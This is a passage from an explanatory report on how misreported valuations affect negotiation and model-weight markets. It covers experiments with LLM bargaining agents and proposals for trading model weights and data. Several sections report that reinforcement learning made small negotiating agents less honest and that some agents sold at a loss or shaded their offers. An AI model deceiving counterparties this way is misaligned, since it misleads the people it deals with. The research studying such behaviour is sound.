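| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
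| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The offers explain why. An agent that knew only the range of the other's valuation usually opened near the end of that range that favoured it. About two thirds of these opening offers would have left the other side with a loss, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when both valuations were public. The better-informed agent could have held out for almost the whole gain from trade, but it opened slightly more softly than under full information and conceded more. The numbers in the offers affected the price more than the agents' written messages did. Removing the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations cut the uninformed buyers' advantage by about half and hardly changed the uninformed sellers' advantage.

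Liang and Xu looked at a different kind of misreport, in which a buyer who expects to sell about 80 units poses as one who expects to sell about 40, to persuade the seller to accept a lower payment. This works only if the buyer also orders fewer units than would be best, so the pair loses some value. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8 per cent of turns on average, while low-demand buyers posed as high-demand ones in 1.3 per cent. The high-demand buyers' final orders were 7.1 per cent below the best level. Theory predicts misreporting in this direction. In equilibrium, how much buyers pretend should also depend on how much they lose from delay, but the agents got that relationship backwards.

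Ignoring the cost of delay, the agents' agreements captured 95.4 per cent of first-best gains. But the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Counting the delay costs that Liang and Xu wrote into the prompts, which ranged from 10 to 60 per cent of a trader's gain per round, the agents captured 66.2 per cent of first-best gains, compared with 96.4 per cent in equilibrium. As in Cramton's model of repeated offers, this loss doesn't show up in the price or the agreement rate.

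### When the valuations are public

Telling the agents each other's valuations should help if private information is the only obstacle. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In each of 30 small markets, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed offer. The rule matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. In one version the agents knew only how the buyers and the sellers ranked by valuation, and in another they knew every valuation.

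| Model | Gains captured, rankings only | Gains captured, exact valuations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Shading caused almost all the losses for GPT-5.1, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Their offers ranked the traders well enough that the matched pairs could have produced more than 99 per cent of the possible gains, but too many bids were below the asks. With exact valuations, all ten models asked for prices further above their costs as sellers than without them, and nine of the ten bid further below their valuations as buyers.

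Theory allows this result but doesn't predict it. If a seller values a good at $30, a buyer values it at $70, and both know this, they can both offer the same price anywhere in between, and neither gains by changing their offer. But if the seller expects a price of $65, the buyer expects $35, and each offers the price they expect, they don't trade. When valuations are public, the seller also doesn't have to worry that the buyer's valuation is low, and each side knows exactly how much it could demand.

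Where the agents could reply to each other, the same information often helped them agree. In one-to-one bargaining with four messages, GPT-5.1 agents reached agreement 93.3 per cent of the time when the valuations were published, and 70 per cent when they were told only whether a worthwhile price existed. But the prices favoured one side much more. With two messages, a GPT-5.1 seller who made the only offer took 97.3 per cent of the gain, and a seller who could only accept or refuse took 0.4 per cent. Disclosure therefore led to more sales in bargaining, where the last trader to speak chooses between a definite price and no sale, and fewer in sealed offers, where neither side sees the other's offer before making its own.

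### When honesty is the best choice

Shading is sensible under the split-the-difference rule, so we can't infer from it whether an agent would be honest when honesty is the best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two models for 30 trials each in a sealed-bid auction based on Vickrey's pricing, in which bidding one's true valuation is always best. One model bid its exact valuation every time. The other did so in only one trial, though its bids were usually close, so making honesty the best strategy doesn't guarantee honest reports. The small misreports did no harm, because the item went to the bidder who valued it most in every trial.

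The larger risk to welfare comes from agents who accept a bad deal. Bergemann and colleagues found that this risk depends on the opponent. When no trade was worthwhile, sellers almost always refused to sell at a loss, but against an o3 buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 per cent of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent. In Liang and Xu's main test, at least one side made a loss in 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the weakest models, and in none between the strongest.

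The prompts may account for part of this difference. Both teams told the agents to refuse loss-making deals, but Bergemann and colleagues also required a step-by-step check before each decision. Their traders only had to compare two numbers, while Liang and Xu's buyers had to estimate expected profit under uncertain demand. Buyers made most of the errors in that study, usually by agreeing to pay more than the goods would bring in.

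### Training agents to bargain for profit

Two of the teams also trained small models in the Qwen3 family, with opposite results. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher reward. The reward was the agent's share of the gain, or zero if there was no sale, and an untrained copy of the model played the other side. Under each of two training methods, the agents got better prices and became less honest. Trained buyers moved the price in their favour by about 45 per cent of the gap between the valuations, and their honesty score fell by 0.35 points.

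In one version, when the buyer didn't know the seller's valuation, training the sellers raised the average price above the buyer's own valuation, so the untrained buyers lost money on average. Training also lowered the honesty score by 0.72 points and the share of negotiations that ended in a sale by 28 percentage points, although every sale would have been worthwhile. The sellers' extra profit on completed sales therefore overstates their gain from training. When both sides ran the same trained model, total gains could also fall, for instance from 90.0 to 83.1 per cent of the maximum in one version where only the buyer knew both valuations.

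Bergemann and colleagues first trained the models to imitate records of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gain, but it made most of them much more willing to walk away. The larger model's agreement rate as a seller against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3 to 49.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then raised that rate to 99.0 per cent, but the seller's share of the gain fell back to 40.2 per cent, close to its original 39.4 per cent.

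Reinforcement learning made agents tougher in one study and more accommodating in the other. The difference in opponents probably explains much of this. An untrained small model accepted bad prices under pressure, so tough offers worked, while GPT-4.1 resisted them and walking away earned nothing. The rewards also differed. Bergemann and colleagues gave most of theirs for well-formed and consistent offers, and their bargaining reward was zero both for refusing a bad deal and for accepting one. After imitation training, their smaller model accepted loss-making deals in 0.25 per cent of cases as a seller against o3-mini, an opponent it had not trained with. After reinforcement learning, it did so in 6.5 per cent.

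None of these rewards depended on whether the agent's statements were true. Bergemann and colleagues recommended aggressive opening offers and pressure tactics in their prompt. Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't instruct their agents to deceive or to be honest. They asked each agent to write down a bargaining strategy that the other side wouldn't see, and the Opus 4.7 seller with the $1.32 loaf wrote that it would open high and concede slowly.

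## What do misreported valuations do in a market for trained models?

Training an agent to bargain changes its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine what it does. Two sides can also bargain over weights themselves. An organisation that has trained a good model can sell a copy of some or all of its weights to another organisation, which blends them into its own model. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2023) made the founding proposal for such a market in *Train 'n Trade*. They were motivated by the cost of training. By one estimate, a single training run of T5, a language model with 11 billion weights, cost about $1.3 million. They also concluded that weights sell at the wrong price unless traders report their valuations truthfully.

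### Blending two models

Suppose organisations A and B have each trained a model of the same design, and B wants to buy A's weights. B keeps its own model and averages each weight with the corresponding one in A's:

new weight = (1 − β) × B's weight + β × A's weight

Two networks trained separately may store the same feature in different places, so averaging them directly can work badly. A trusted broker first rearranges A's network to line up with B's. The broker then tries different values of β on its own test data, keeps the best one, and privately tells B how much the blend would improve B's model. B can decide whether to buy before seeing any of A's weights.

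Huang and colleagues first tested blending without any payments. Two networks learned to classify small images, and each had a tenth of the usual examples for half of the categories. Trained alone, they classified 21.67 and 15.89 per cent of the test images correctly. With blending after each round of training, they reached 31.69 and 31.82 per cent, so there were gains to share.

A buyer can also take only some layers, the successive stages of a network, but this can make its model worse. In a test on handwritten digits with five-layer networks, A scored 71.29 per cent alone, 78.86 per cent when it traded the first two layers, and 66.28 per cent when it traded the last two. Buyers rely on the broker's trial to avoid such losses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest broker could misstate the gain or use both sides' models for itself. They suggest that transaction fees could give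 a neutral party a reason to act as broker.

### The broker's price

If B wants to buy, both sides report a valuation to the broker, who applies Nash's bargaining formula. For a one-way sale, the formula reduces to the split-the-difference rule.

Often each side would gain from the other's weights. The broker then works out a midpoint for each set of weights, and the side with the less valuable set pays the difference. Suppose A's weights are worth $70 to B, B's weights are worth $20 to A, and neither loses anything by sharing. The midpoints are $35 and $10, so B pays A $25. A gets $20 of value from B's weights plus $25 in cash, and B gets $70 of value from A's weights minus the $25 it pays, so each is $45 better off.

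### How the seller estimates the buyer's gain

Huang and colleagues advise a seller to report a figure as close as possible to the buyer's valuation, since that brings the highest price. They call this figure the seller's valuation, but it is an asking price. To find it, the seller has to estimate how much the buyer would gain, and the paper offers two methods for doing this.

The first is a theorem about linear models, which predict a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The broker tells A the share α of B's weights in A's best blend, the share β of A's weights in B's best blend, and the factor by which blending would shrink A's error. From these, Theorem 4.1 in the paper gives lower and upper bounds on the factor by which B's error would shrink. Geometrically, each model is a point, and its error is its squared distance from the ideal model. If A knows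 how much closer it would get to the ideal by moving, say, a fifth of the way towards B, that limits where B can be, and therefore how much B could gain by moving towards A.

These limits can be very wide. Suppose A's error is 1, B's error is 4, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated. The best blend for both is 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B. Its error is 0.8, which reduces A's error by a factor of 1.25 and B's by 5. The theorem's lower limit for B's factor is about 0.04, and it sets no upper limit. A learns nothing from these limits, because B would not have asked for a quote unless its factor was above 1.

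The same three numbers can tell A much more. If both sides gain from blending and the broker chooses the blends that minimise this distance, both blends are the same model, the point nearest the ideal on the line between A and B. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

B's factor = 1 + (β/α)² × (A's factor − 1)

In the example this is 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5. In the linear case the seller may have little left to guess, though large neural networks don't follow this geometry as neatly.

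The second method uses Myerson's formula for a take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the seller's own valuation set to zero:

P = [1 − F(P)]/F′(P)

where F and its density F′ describe the buyer's prior. But the broker doesn't charge the price that the seller names. It charges the midpoint between that price and the buyer's report, so the formula finds the best price for a rule that this market doesn't use.

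### The pricing experiment

Huang and colleagues tested their pricing on two linear models, each with 1,000 weights to learn. Model A had 500 examples, and model B had 800 with random errors in the answers. Neither had enough examples to determine all the weights. The broker had 10,000 examples and knew the ideal model. In each of 100 rounds, both models received a little training, followed by a chance to trade.

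A's model was better in the first half of the experiment, and its weights sold for more than B's. B's model later became better, and the price of its weights rose as the price of A's fell. By the end, trading had reduced A's error on new data by 42.84 per cent and B's by 23.88 per cent, compared with training alone.

To set the prices, the experimenters gave each buyer a valuation equal to its measured gain, and each seller reported the lower limit from the theorem. They compared the resulting price with the price in an "optimal" case, where the seller's report equals the buyer's valuation and, as they describe it, "both parties report their valuations truthfully". The two prices differed, which they took as a reason to give traders incentives for honesty. They suggest that sellers could narrow the difference by learning from past transactions.

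Huang and colleagues show the gap on a chart but don't state its size as an amount or a percentage. They also don't say whether it prevented any sales, so the experiment supports a claim about prices but not about welfare.

### Which report is the honest one?

The seller in the optimal case doesn't report truthfully. Suppose A's weights are worth $70 to B, the theorem's lower limit is $40, and selling a copy costs A nothing, so the least A would accept is $0. Different reports then have the following results.

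| Seller's report | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (the true valuation) | $35 | $35 | $35 |
| $40 (the lower limit) | $55 | $55 | $15 |
| $70 (the "optimal" case) | $70 | $70 | $0 |
| $80 (an estimate that is too high) | no sale | $0 | $0 |

Huang and colleagues would measure a gap of $15 here, between $55 and $70, and conclude that the price is too low. But compared with the price under honest reports, it is $20 too high. Their benchmark is the price that gives the seller the whole gain, not the price that honest reports would produce.

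The gap also has no effect on welfare. An honest buyer never reports a value below the lower limit, so the sale always goes through, and the two gains add up to $70 in each of the first three rows. A seller who reports the lower limit gives up some money to be certain of a sale.

This can even be the seller's most profitable report. If the seller believes that the buyer's gain is equally likely to be anything between a lower and an upper limit, reporting the lower limit is best as long as the upper limit is no more than three times the lower one. With limits of $40 and $120, the best report is $40. If the upper limit is $180 instead, the best report is $60, and some worthwhile sales will fail.

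The buyer has the usual incentive to report less than the true gain, but the experiment leaves this out by setting the buyer's report equal to the measured gain. A buyer with a $70 gain who reports $50 pays $45 instead of $55. If the buyer reports $39, which is too low, the sale fails and the pair loses $70. The safety of the lower limit therefore depends on the buyer reporting honestly, which the seller can't count on.

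### What changes when the seller keeps the item

In an ordinary sale, the seller's valuation reflects what they lose by giving up the item. A seller of model weights keeps the model, so they bear only the cost of delivery, which includes lining up and testing the two models, and any profit lost because the buyer becomes a stronger rival. Welfare after the sale includes the model's value to both sides, so the gain from trade is the buyer's full valuation minus these two costs.

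If both costs are close to zero, nearly every sale is worthwhile, even to a buyer who would pay only a dollar. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out completing all of these sales, because only the buyer's valuation is private and every sale would go through at a price of zero. But the seller would then earn nothing.

Suppose a copy costs nothing to deliver, the seller loses nothing to competition, and buyers' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The possible gain then averages $50 per buyer. The table assumes that buyers report honestly.

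| Rule and seller's report | Buyers who get the model | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Share of gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference, seller reports $0 | 100% | $25.00 | $25.00 | 0% |
| Split the difference, seller reports $33.33 | 67% | $33.33 | $11.11 | 11% |
| Split the difference, seller reports $50 | 50% | $31.25 | $6.25 | 25% |
| Posted price of $50 | 50% | $25.00 | $12.50 | 25% |
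| Seller knows the buyer's valuation and reports it | 100% | $50.00 | $0 | 0% |

At a posted price of $50, half of the buyers go without a copy that would have cost nothing to provide. Their valuations average $25, so the loss averaged over all buyers is $12.50 out of a possible $50. Under the split-the-difference rule, a seller does best to report $33.33, which excludes a third of the buyers and reduces the average loss to $5.56.

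In the third row, the seller follows the formula in *Train 'n Trade*. With these buyers it gives a report of $50, which the broker averages with the buyer's report. The seller earns $2.08 less per buyer than with the best report, and more than twice as much value is lost. The correct formula for this market halves the right-hand side, as in the seller's calculation in the running example.

In the last row, the seller takes the whole gain from trade, but no sale fails. Huang and colleagues recommend better estimates of the buyer's gain, which would move the market towards this outcome. Better estimates would raise welfare if sellers had been asking some buyers for more than they would pay. Otherwise, they would only move money from buyers to sellers.

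A price of zero also doesn't cover the cost of training, so some lost sales may be necessary to have a model to sell at all. Suppose a seller spent $20,000 on training and faces 1,000 of these buyers. The lowest posted price that recovers the cost is $27.64, which excludes the 28 per cent of buyers with the lowest valuations but loses only 7.6 per cent of the possible gains. The most profitable price, $50, brings in $25,000, leaving a $5,000 profit after training, but loses 25 per cent of the gains.

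Copying also lets a buyer become a seller. B could resell A's weights at a lower price, and A would have to match it or lose the remaining buyers. Huang and colleagues suggest marking the weights or keeping a record of transactions, which would help A trace an unauthorised copy.

### Selling to a rival

The seller's valuation is well above zero if the buyer competes for the same customers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Multi-Party Machine Learning*, studied firms that pool their data through a platform and receive better models in return. Each firm's profit depends on the quality of its own model and its rivals' models.

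In their simulations, a firm's profit is its model quality times the market's total quality raised to an exponent between −1 and 0. An exponent of −1 means the market doesn't grow, so one firm's gain is another's loss. Suppose two firms both have quality 1, and a purchase would raise the buyer's quality to 2. With profits scaled to dollars, the results for two growth rates are as follows.

| | Profit of each firm before | Buyer's profit after | Seller's profit after | Change in total |
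|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market does not grow (power −1) | $50.00 | $66.67 | $33.33 | $0 |
| Market grows (power −0.5) | $70.71 | $115.47 | $57.74 | +$31.79 |

In the first market, the buyer would pay at most $16.67 and the seller would need at least $16.67, so there is nothing to gain from trade. In the second, the seller needs about $13 and the buyer would pay up to about $45. Honest reports would set a price of about $29. If the seller claims to expect a loss of $35, the price rises to about $40. If the seller claims a loss of $50, the sale fails and the pair misses out on a gain of almost $32. The seller's expected loss is hard for others to check, so someone selling weights to a rival can exaggerate just as the seller in the running example can. The impossibility theorem applies again when neither side knows the other's figure and the possible ranges overlap.

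Chen and colleagues found that the theorem can fail in their setting for two reasons. A firm can hide some of its data but can't pretend to have more than it has, since the platform tests every contribution, and a firm that stays out still has to compete with the others. The platform charges each firm the difference between its profit with the new model and the profit it would have made by staying out, which the platform estimates from the data the firm contributed. If a firm hides data, it appears to make less profit by staying out, so the platform charges it more and it has no reason to hide any. If no firm's improvement hurts another, then under this payment rule firms report their data truthfully and join voluntarily, the outcome is efficient, and the platform never loses money.

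When firms do compete, whether rules with all four properties exist depends on how fast the market grows. Chen and colleagues searched for such rules by computer in a market with two firms, and found none when the market didn't grow. The faster it grew, the more the firms could differ in the size of their data before such rules ceased to exist. At a power of about −0.67, one firm could have 10,000 times as much data as the other.

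A sale to a rival can also harm firms that have no part in it. Suppose a better model would earn a firm $10 and cost each of its three rivals $4. The four firms together would lose $2, so Chen and colleagues' efficient rule would not give that firm the model. But if one of the rivals sells it the weights for $7, both traders gain $3 and the other two rivals lose $4 each. The sale would reduce the four firms' total profit even if both traders reported their valuations truthfully. These totals leave out customers, who may benefit from the better model.

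### What later proposals assume about reports

Later proposals for model markets differ in what traders must report, and several take the valuations as given. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) uses five versions of an image classifier, trained on 10,000 to 50,000 images, with accuracies from 85.90 to 95.29 per cent. Its simulations set the seller's cost at 1 per cent of the number of training images and the buyer's valuation of the weakest version at 120.

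In *Cost-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Coordination for Model Markets*, by Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), a broker combines several sellers' models into one service and sends each input to the models that handle it best for their cost. On fifteen datasets, this method had the highest average welfare of the four tested. Welfare here means prediction quality minus the cost of running the models, which the experimenters measured from running times. It excludes payments, and the experiments didn't simulate negotiation.

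Buyers in this market report the most they are willing to pay. The broker negotiates a price up to that amount and must refuse the request if the price can't cover the costs and the broker's fee. Suppose the service is worth $80 to the buyer, and the costs and fee come to $35. Stating a budget of $40 caps the price at $40, but a buyer who states $34 gets nothing and loses a gain of $45. The trade-off between a lower price and the risk of no trade is the same as in any split-the-difference sale, but the welfare results assume that buyers have already resolved it.

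*An Auction-based Marketplace for Model Trading in Federated Learning* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier proposal that tried to get buyers to report their valuations truthfully. It considers organisations such as hospitals and banks that train models together without sharing their data. Each organisation bids for the others' weights by stating how much it would pay for each unit of improvement, then pays according to the improvement it actually gets. Each bidder's valuation is private, and valuations can differ widely. In the paper's example, a 1 per cent gain in performance brings one company $1 million and another only $1,000.

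Cui and colleagues argue that no buyer will bid their true valuation if the seller offers a copy to everyone, because each buyer is then sure to win and has a reason to bid less. They propose limiting the number of copies and letting only a random selection of sellers trade in each round. But when extra copies cost nothing to make, limiting them wastes possible gains from trade. With ten honest buyers whose valuations are evenly spread between $0 and $100, selling only five copies loses 27 per cent of the possible gains on average. A posted price of $50 loses about as much, but it gives buyers no reason to lie even when copies are unlimited.

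Even when the number of copies is limited, buyers can gain by misreporting under some payment rules. Cui and colleagues compare their design with an auction in which each winner pays the next-highest bid. In their example, there are two copies, the bids are 35, 22, 13, 11 and 1, and the winners pay 22 and 13. If the first buyer had bid 20 instead of 35, they would still have won an identical copy and would have paid only 13. Charging both winners 13, the highest losing bid, would remove this incentive. Cui and colleagues' own rule also ties each winner's payment to the bid of the buyer ranked just below, so a buyer can still gain by bidding less to take a lower winning place.

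The simulated buyers in their experiments follow fixed bidding rules, so the experiments don't test whether buyers bid honestly. The experiments mainly measure trading volume, the total amount buyers pay, which can rise while the models get worse. With one type of bidder on the handwritten digits, switching from the simpler auction to their design raised trading volume from 61.88 to 93.20 but lowered average accuracy from 97.87 to 97.41 per cent.

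Ren, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *TripleWin*, include the people who supply the training data. Their market adjusts the prices of data and models in turn until neither changes. The final price of a model is the same for every buyer:

price = [model cost + (1 + margin) × total of the data sellers' minimum prices]/(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the fraction of a model's price that the rule counts when setting payments for data. With a model cost of $3, a margin of 10 per cent, eight datasets with a minimum price of 25 cents each, and ρ at 0.6, the price is $13. The formula does not include a buyer's maximum price, which determines only whether the buyer accepts. Buyers therefore have no reason to lie, just as with a posted price. In Ren and colleagues' simulations, buyers' limits ranged from $25 to $100 and the average price was $14.46, so it isn't surprising that over 98 per cent of possible sales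 went through.

The incentive to misreport moves to the data sellers, because their minimum prices are private and enter the formula directly. If one of the eight sellers claims a minimum of $1.25 instead of $0.25, the price of the model rises from $13 to $15.75. If the eight datasets contribute equally to the model, that seller receives about $1.19 more, and every buyer in the simulated range would still buy. Ren and colleagues write that at the final prices "no participant has an incentive to adjust its pricing decision further", but this holds only if the reported minimum prices are true. They leave strategic behaviour to future work.

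## Can the value of a model be measured instead of reported?

A broker can test a model before anyone pays for it, as the broker in *Train 'n Trade* does with its trial merges. Tests can catch a seller who misstates the model's quality, for example by claiming that it classifies 95 per cent of images correctly when the true figure is 86. But buyers and sellers can also misstate their valuations, and tests reveal much less about those, so honest reports still matter.

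### Quality claims and valuations

Overstating a model's quality can cause a sale that leaves the buyer and seller worse off overall, which shading a valuation can't do. Suppose selling a model to a rival would cost the seller $30 in lost business. The seller claims the model is worth $70 to the buyer, but it is worth only $10. If they trade at $50, the seller gains $20 and the buyer loses $40, so together they are $20 worse off than without the sale. A test that showed the claim was false would stop the sale.

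A broker can't learn what a buyer would pay for a good model by testing the model's accuracy. In the simulations of *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry*, the most accurate image classifier is worth 273 to one type of buyer and 560 to another. Even a broker who measures the improvement perfectly doesn't know which type the buyer is. Under the split-the-difference rule, a buyer who values the classifier at 560 gains by pretending to value it at 273.

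Measuring training costs puts a ceiling on a buyer's valuation. Suppose a buyer could train the model they need for $100, or buy a partly suitable model and finish the training for $30. No buyer would pay more than $70 for the partly suitable model. A buyer who values the finished model at $200 would pay up to the full $70. A buyer who values it at $60 wouldn't spend $100 on training, and would pay at most $30 for the partly suitable model. The broker can measure the two training costs but not how much the buyer values the finished model. The ceiling also doesn't stop buyers from shading, because shading means reporting a valuation that is too low.

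### When testing costs money

A seller knows that a buyer who has to pay for a test may skip it. In the costly verification game, the seller lists several versions of a model with prices, and the buyer orders one. The seller then chooses which version to deliver, while the buyer decides whether to test it before paying. To test it, the buyer runs the model on some examples and accepts it if it gets enough right. With 100 images and a pass mark of 91, a classifier with 95.29 per cent accuracy passes 98 per cent of the time, and one with 85.90 per cent accuracy passes about 9 per cent of the time.

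To see how the two decisions interact, assume that the test is perfect and costs the buyer $4. The good version is worth $100 to the buyer, costs the seller $30 to supply and sells for $60. The basic version is worth $20 and costs $10. If the buyer always tested, the seller would always deliver the good version, and the tests would be a waste of money. If the buyer never tested, the seller would always deliver the basic version. In equilibrium both act unpredictably:

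- The seller cheats on 10 per cent of orders. Testing then saves the buyer a $40 loss one time in ten, which is exactly what the test costs.
- The buyer tests 40 per cent of deliveries. A seller who cheats earns $50 when the buyer doesn't test and nothing when the buyer does, or $30 on average, the same as from honesty.

The buyer expects to gain $32, compared with $40 if quality were visible. If the test cost $8, the seller would cheat on 20 per cent of orders and the buyer's gain would fall to $24.

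At a fixed price, only the buyer benefits from a cheaper test. But a seller who can choose the price benefits too, because buyers will pay more for a version they can check. The next table gives the highest price a buyer would accept for the good version.

| Cost of the test | Highest price | Seller's average profit | Orders on which the seller cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100.00 | $70.00 | 0% |
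| $4 | $95.78 | $65.78 | 5% |
| $8 | $90.98 | $60.98 | 11% |
| $15 | $80.00 | $50.00 | 25% |
| $20 | $60.00 | $30.00 | 50% |

If the test costs more than $20, the seller can't sell the good version at any price and makes only a $10 profit from the basic version. The seller is therefore worse off when it could cheat freely than when customers can check cheaply.

A price can also be too low for testing to work. In an example from the paper, the basic version is worth $11 and priced at $9, the good version is worth $1,000 and priced at $10, and testing costs almost nothing. A buyer who orders the good version and receives the basic one still gains $1, so they would accept it and have no reason to test. The seller therefore always delivers the basic version, and the buyer does best to order that and gain $2. If the good version were priced at $500, the buyer would refuse a basic one, so the threat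 of a test would be credible and the buyer could expect to gain nearly $500.

### Hiding the buyer's order

Some regulators want to stop sellers from using a customer's order to treat that customer worse. The same paper examines a rule that makes the seller settle on a delivery plan for every version before seeing the order, and concludes that hiding orders in this way never helps the buyer or the seller. A buyer who expects an honest delivery has no reason to pay for a test, and a buyer who expects to be cheated orders the basic version instead. Since nobody tests, the seller would deliver the basic version whatever the order, so only the basic version sells. In the example above, the seller's profit would drop from $65.78 to $10.

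This argument assumes that the buyer is certain what the seller plans to do. The paper allows both sides to act at random when orders are visible. If we also allow that when orders are hidden, the outcome with 10 per cent cheating and 40 per cent testing is still an equilibrium, since neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour. Hiding orders also makes a market without tests possible. When orders are visible, a buyer can escape this by ordering the good version, because the seller then has to take the possibility of a test into account.

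### Paying sellers for accurate descriptions

A platform can test every model once, so that each buyer doesn't have to, and pay sellers according to how well their descriptions match the results. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) design such a market in *LLM eBay* for fine-tuned language models, which are existing models trained further on a particular kind of text. A buyer who wants a model with a certain writing style can save training by starting from one with a similar style. To compare styles, a program converts a sample of text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar styles have vectors close together. In tests on three model families, the training a buyer still needed rose roughly in line with the squared distance between the two styles' vectors.

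Each seller reports a style vector v̂. The platform has the model write answers to a set of prompts that the seller hasn't seen, and converts them into a second vector, y. It shows buyers the average of the two, so a false claim shifts the published description by only half as much as the claim itself. For each sale at a posted price p, the seller receives

p + λp × max(2v̂·y − |v̂|², −δ)

The seller's score is 2v̂·y − |v̂|², where v̂·y is the sum of the products of matching entries of v̂ and y, and |v̂|² is the sum of the squared entries of v̂. The number λ sets how much the score matters, and δ limits how far a bad score can cut the payment. Shen and colleagues set λ to 0.6 and δ to 0.2, so a seller loses at most 12 per cent of the price.

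If the test is right on average and the limit doesn't apply, a seller with true style v can expect a score of

|v|² − |v̂ − v|²

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is the squared distance between the report and the truth, so an honest report has the highest expected score. Suppose the price is $100 and the true style is (1, 0). An honest seller expects a score of 1 and a payment of $160. A seller who reports (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to a popular style, expects a score of 0.6 and a payment of $136.

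The false description may also bring in more buyers. Let q be the number of sales under an honest report, m the profit on each, and S the score, and let q′ and S′ be the sales and the score under a false report. Honesty is the seller's best choice exactly when, for every false report,

E[(q′ − q)m] ≤ λp E[q′(S − S′)]

where E means the average over possible test results. The left side is the profit from extra sales, and the right side is the money lost through lower scores. If each sale costs the seller $87, an honest seller earns $73 per sale, or $730 from ten sales. The seller who reports (0.8, 0.6) earns $49 per sale and needs fifteen sales to do better. A seller with only one customer needs just one more, so the scheme is weakest against sellers whose true style few people want.

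Under the formula, the buyer pays $100 and an honest seller receives $160 on average, so someone has to supply the other $60. The platform could deduct $60 from every payment to a seller. An honest seller would then earn $13 per sale, and the seller who reports (0.8, 0.6) would lose $11, so the lie would no longer be profitable. But at the noise level that Shen and colleagues assume, an honest seller's payment varies by about $18 either way. Without a limit on bad scores, nearly a quarter of honest sellers would lose money through bad luck.

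### What the simulations assumed and what the experiment measured

Most results for this market come from simulations with 50 sellers and 500 buyers, in which 40 per cent of the sellers shifted their claims towards the style that some buyer wanted. The benchmark is a market in which buyers see every true style.

| Market | Share of ideal welfare | Saving compared with training from the base model |
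|---|---|---|
| Buyers rely on sellers' claims | 85.5% | 64.0% |
| The platform tests, but payments are fixed | 93.6% | 66.0% |
| The platform tests and scores affect payments | 96.3% | 72.4% |

Welfare here means buyers' savings after they have paid the price. It leaves out sellers' profits and the cost of the bonuses.

Testing seems to matter much more than scoring. In a separate comparison that removed one component at a time, a market with the test but without scored payments reached 95.9 per cent, so scoring added only 0.4 percentage points. The simulation also can't show that scored payments make sellers honest, because Shen and colleagues built in that assumption. They used a rule that shrinks the strength of misreporting by a set factor as λ rises, to 30 per cent of its starting level at λ = 0.6, rather than working out each seller's most profitable report. They describe the rule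 as an input to the simulation, not a solution of the reporting game.

They also measured real training, using two small language models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2-1.5B, with eight fine-tuned versions of each. The buyers' tasks were answering medical questions, writing business emails and giving technical support. Each market rule picked a version, and the team counted the training steps that version needed to reach a fixed standard on the buyer's task. Over 30 comparisons, versions picked by the full scheme needed 366 steps on average, and those picked by sellers' claims needed 400. This is a reduction of 8.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.0 to 15.9 per cent.

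Testing with fixed payments needed about 380 steps, and the best possible choice about 351. Better matching therefore saves some real training, though the interval is wide and the saving may be very small. The simulated saving of 72.4 per cent is much larger, partly because it compares the market with training from the base model. The measured improvement would save the buyer $8.50 on a training run that costs $100 with unchecked claims. The experiment measured how quickly models learn, so it provides no evidence on whether real sellers would describe their models more honestly.

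### When the measurement becomes the price

Researchers have standard ways to measure how much a dataset improves a model. The leave-one-out method compares the model with and without the data. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages the improvement over every order in which the datasets could have been added. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that neither gives a good price for the data when sellers have private costs, such as the cost of preparing the data or the loss of privacy.

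Suppose sellers A and B have interchangeable datasets, and a buyer who gets either one gains $100. Supplying the data costs A $20 and B $30. The platform asks both sellers for their costs and buys from whichever reports the lower cost, so it buys from A if both report honestly.

| Payment rule | A's payment if honest | A's profit if honest | A's profit from claiming a cost of $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
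| Leave-one-out | $0 | −$20 | $0 |
| Shapley value | $50 | $30 | $50 |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | $30 | $10 | $0 |

The leave-one-out method pays A nothing because B's data could have replaced A's, so A does better to exaggerate its cost and avoid the sale. The Shapley value gives A $50 for what its data would have added without B. A gets the same $50 if the platform buys from B instead, so it would rather exaggerate its cost and collect the money without supplying anything. Either lie makes the platform buy from B, which wastes $10. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule pays A what the platform would otherwise have spent on B, and A gains nothing by lying.

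Fan and colleagues worked through a small market in which one buyer wants to estimate an average and three sellers have estimates based on their own data. When a seller reports a higher cost, the platform uses less of that seller's data and more of the others'. One seller, whose true cost factor is 5, does best to report 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. Leave-one-out payments credit the seller with the buyer's whole improvement, including the part that comes from the other sellers' extra data, without deducting what that data cost to supply.

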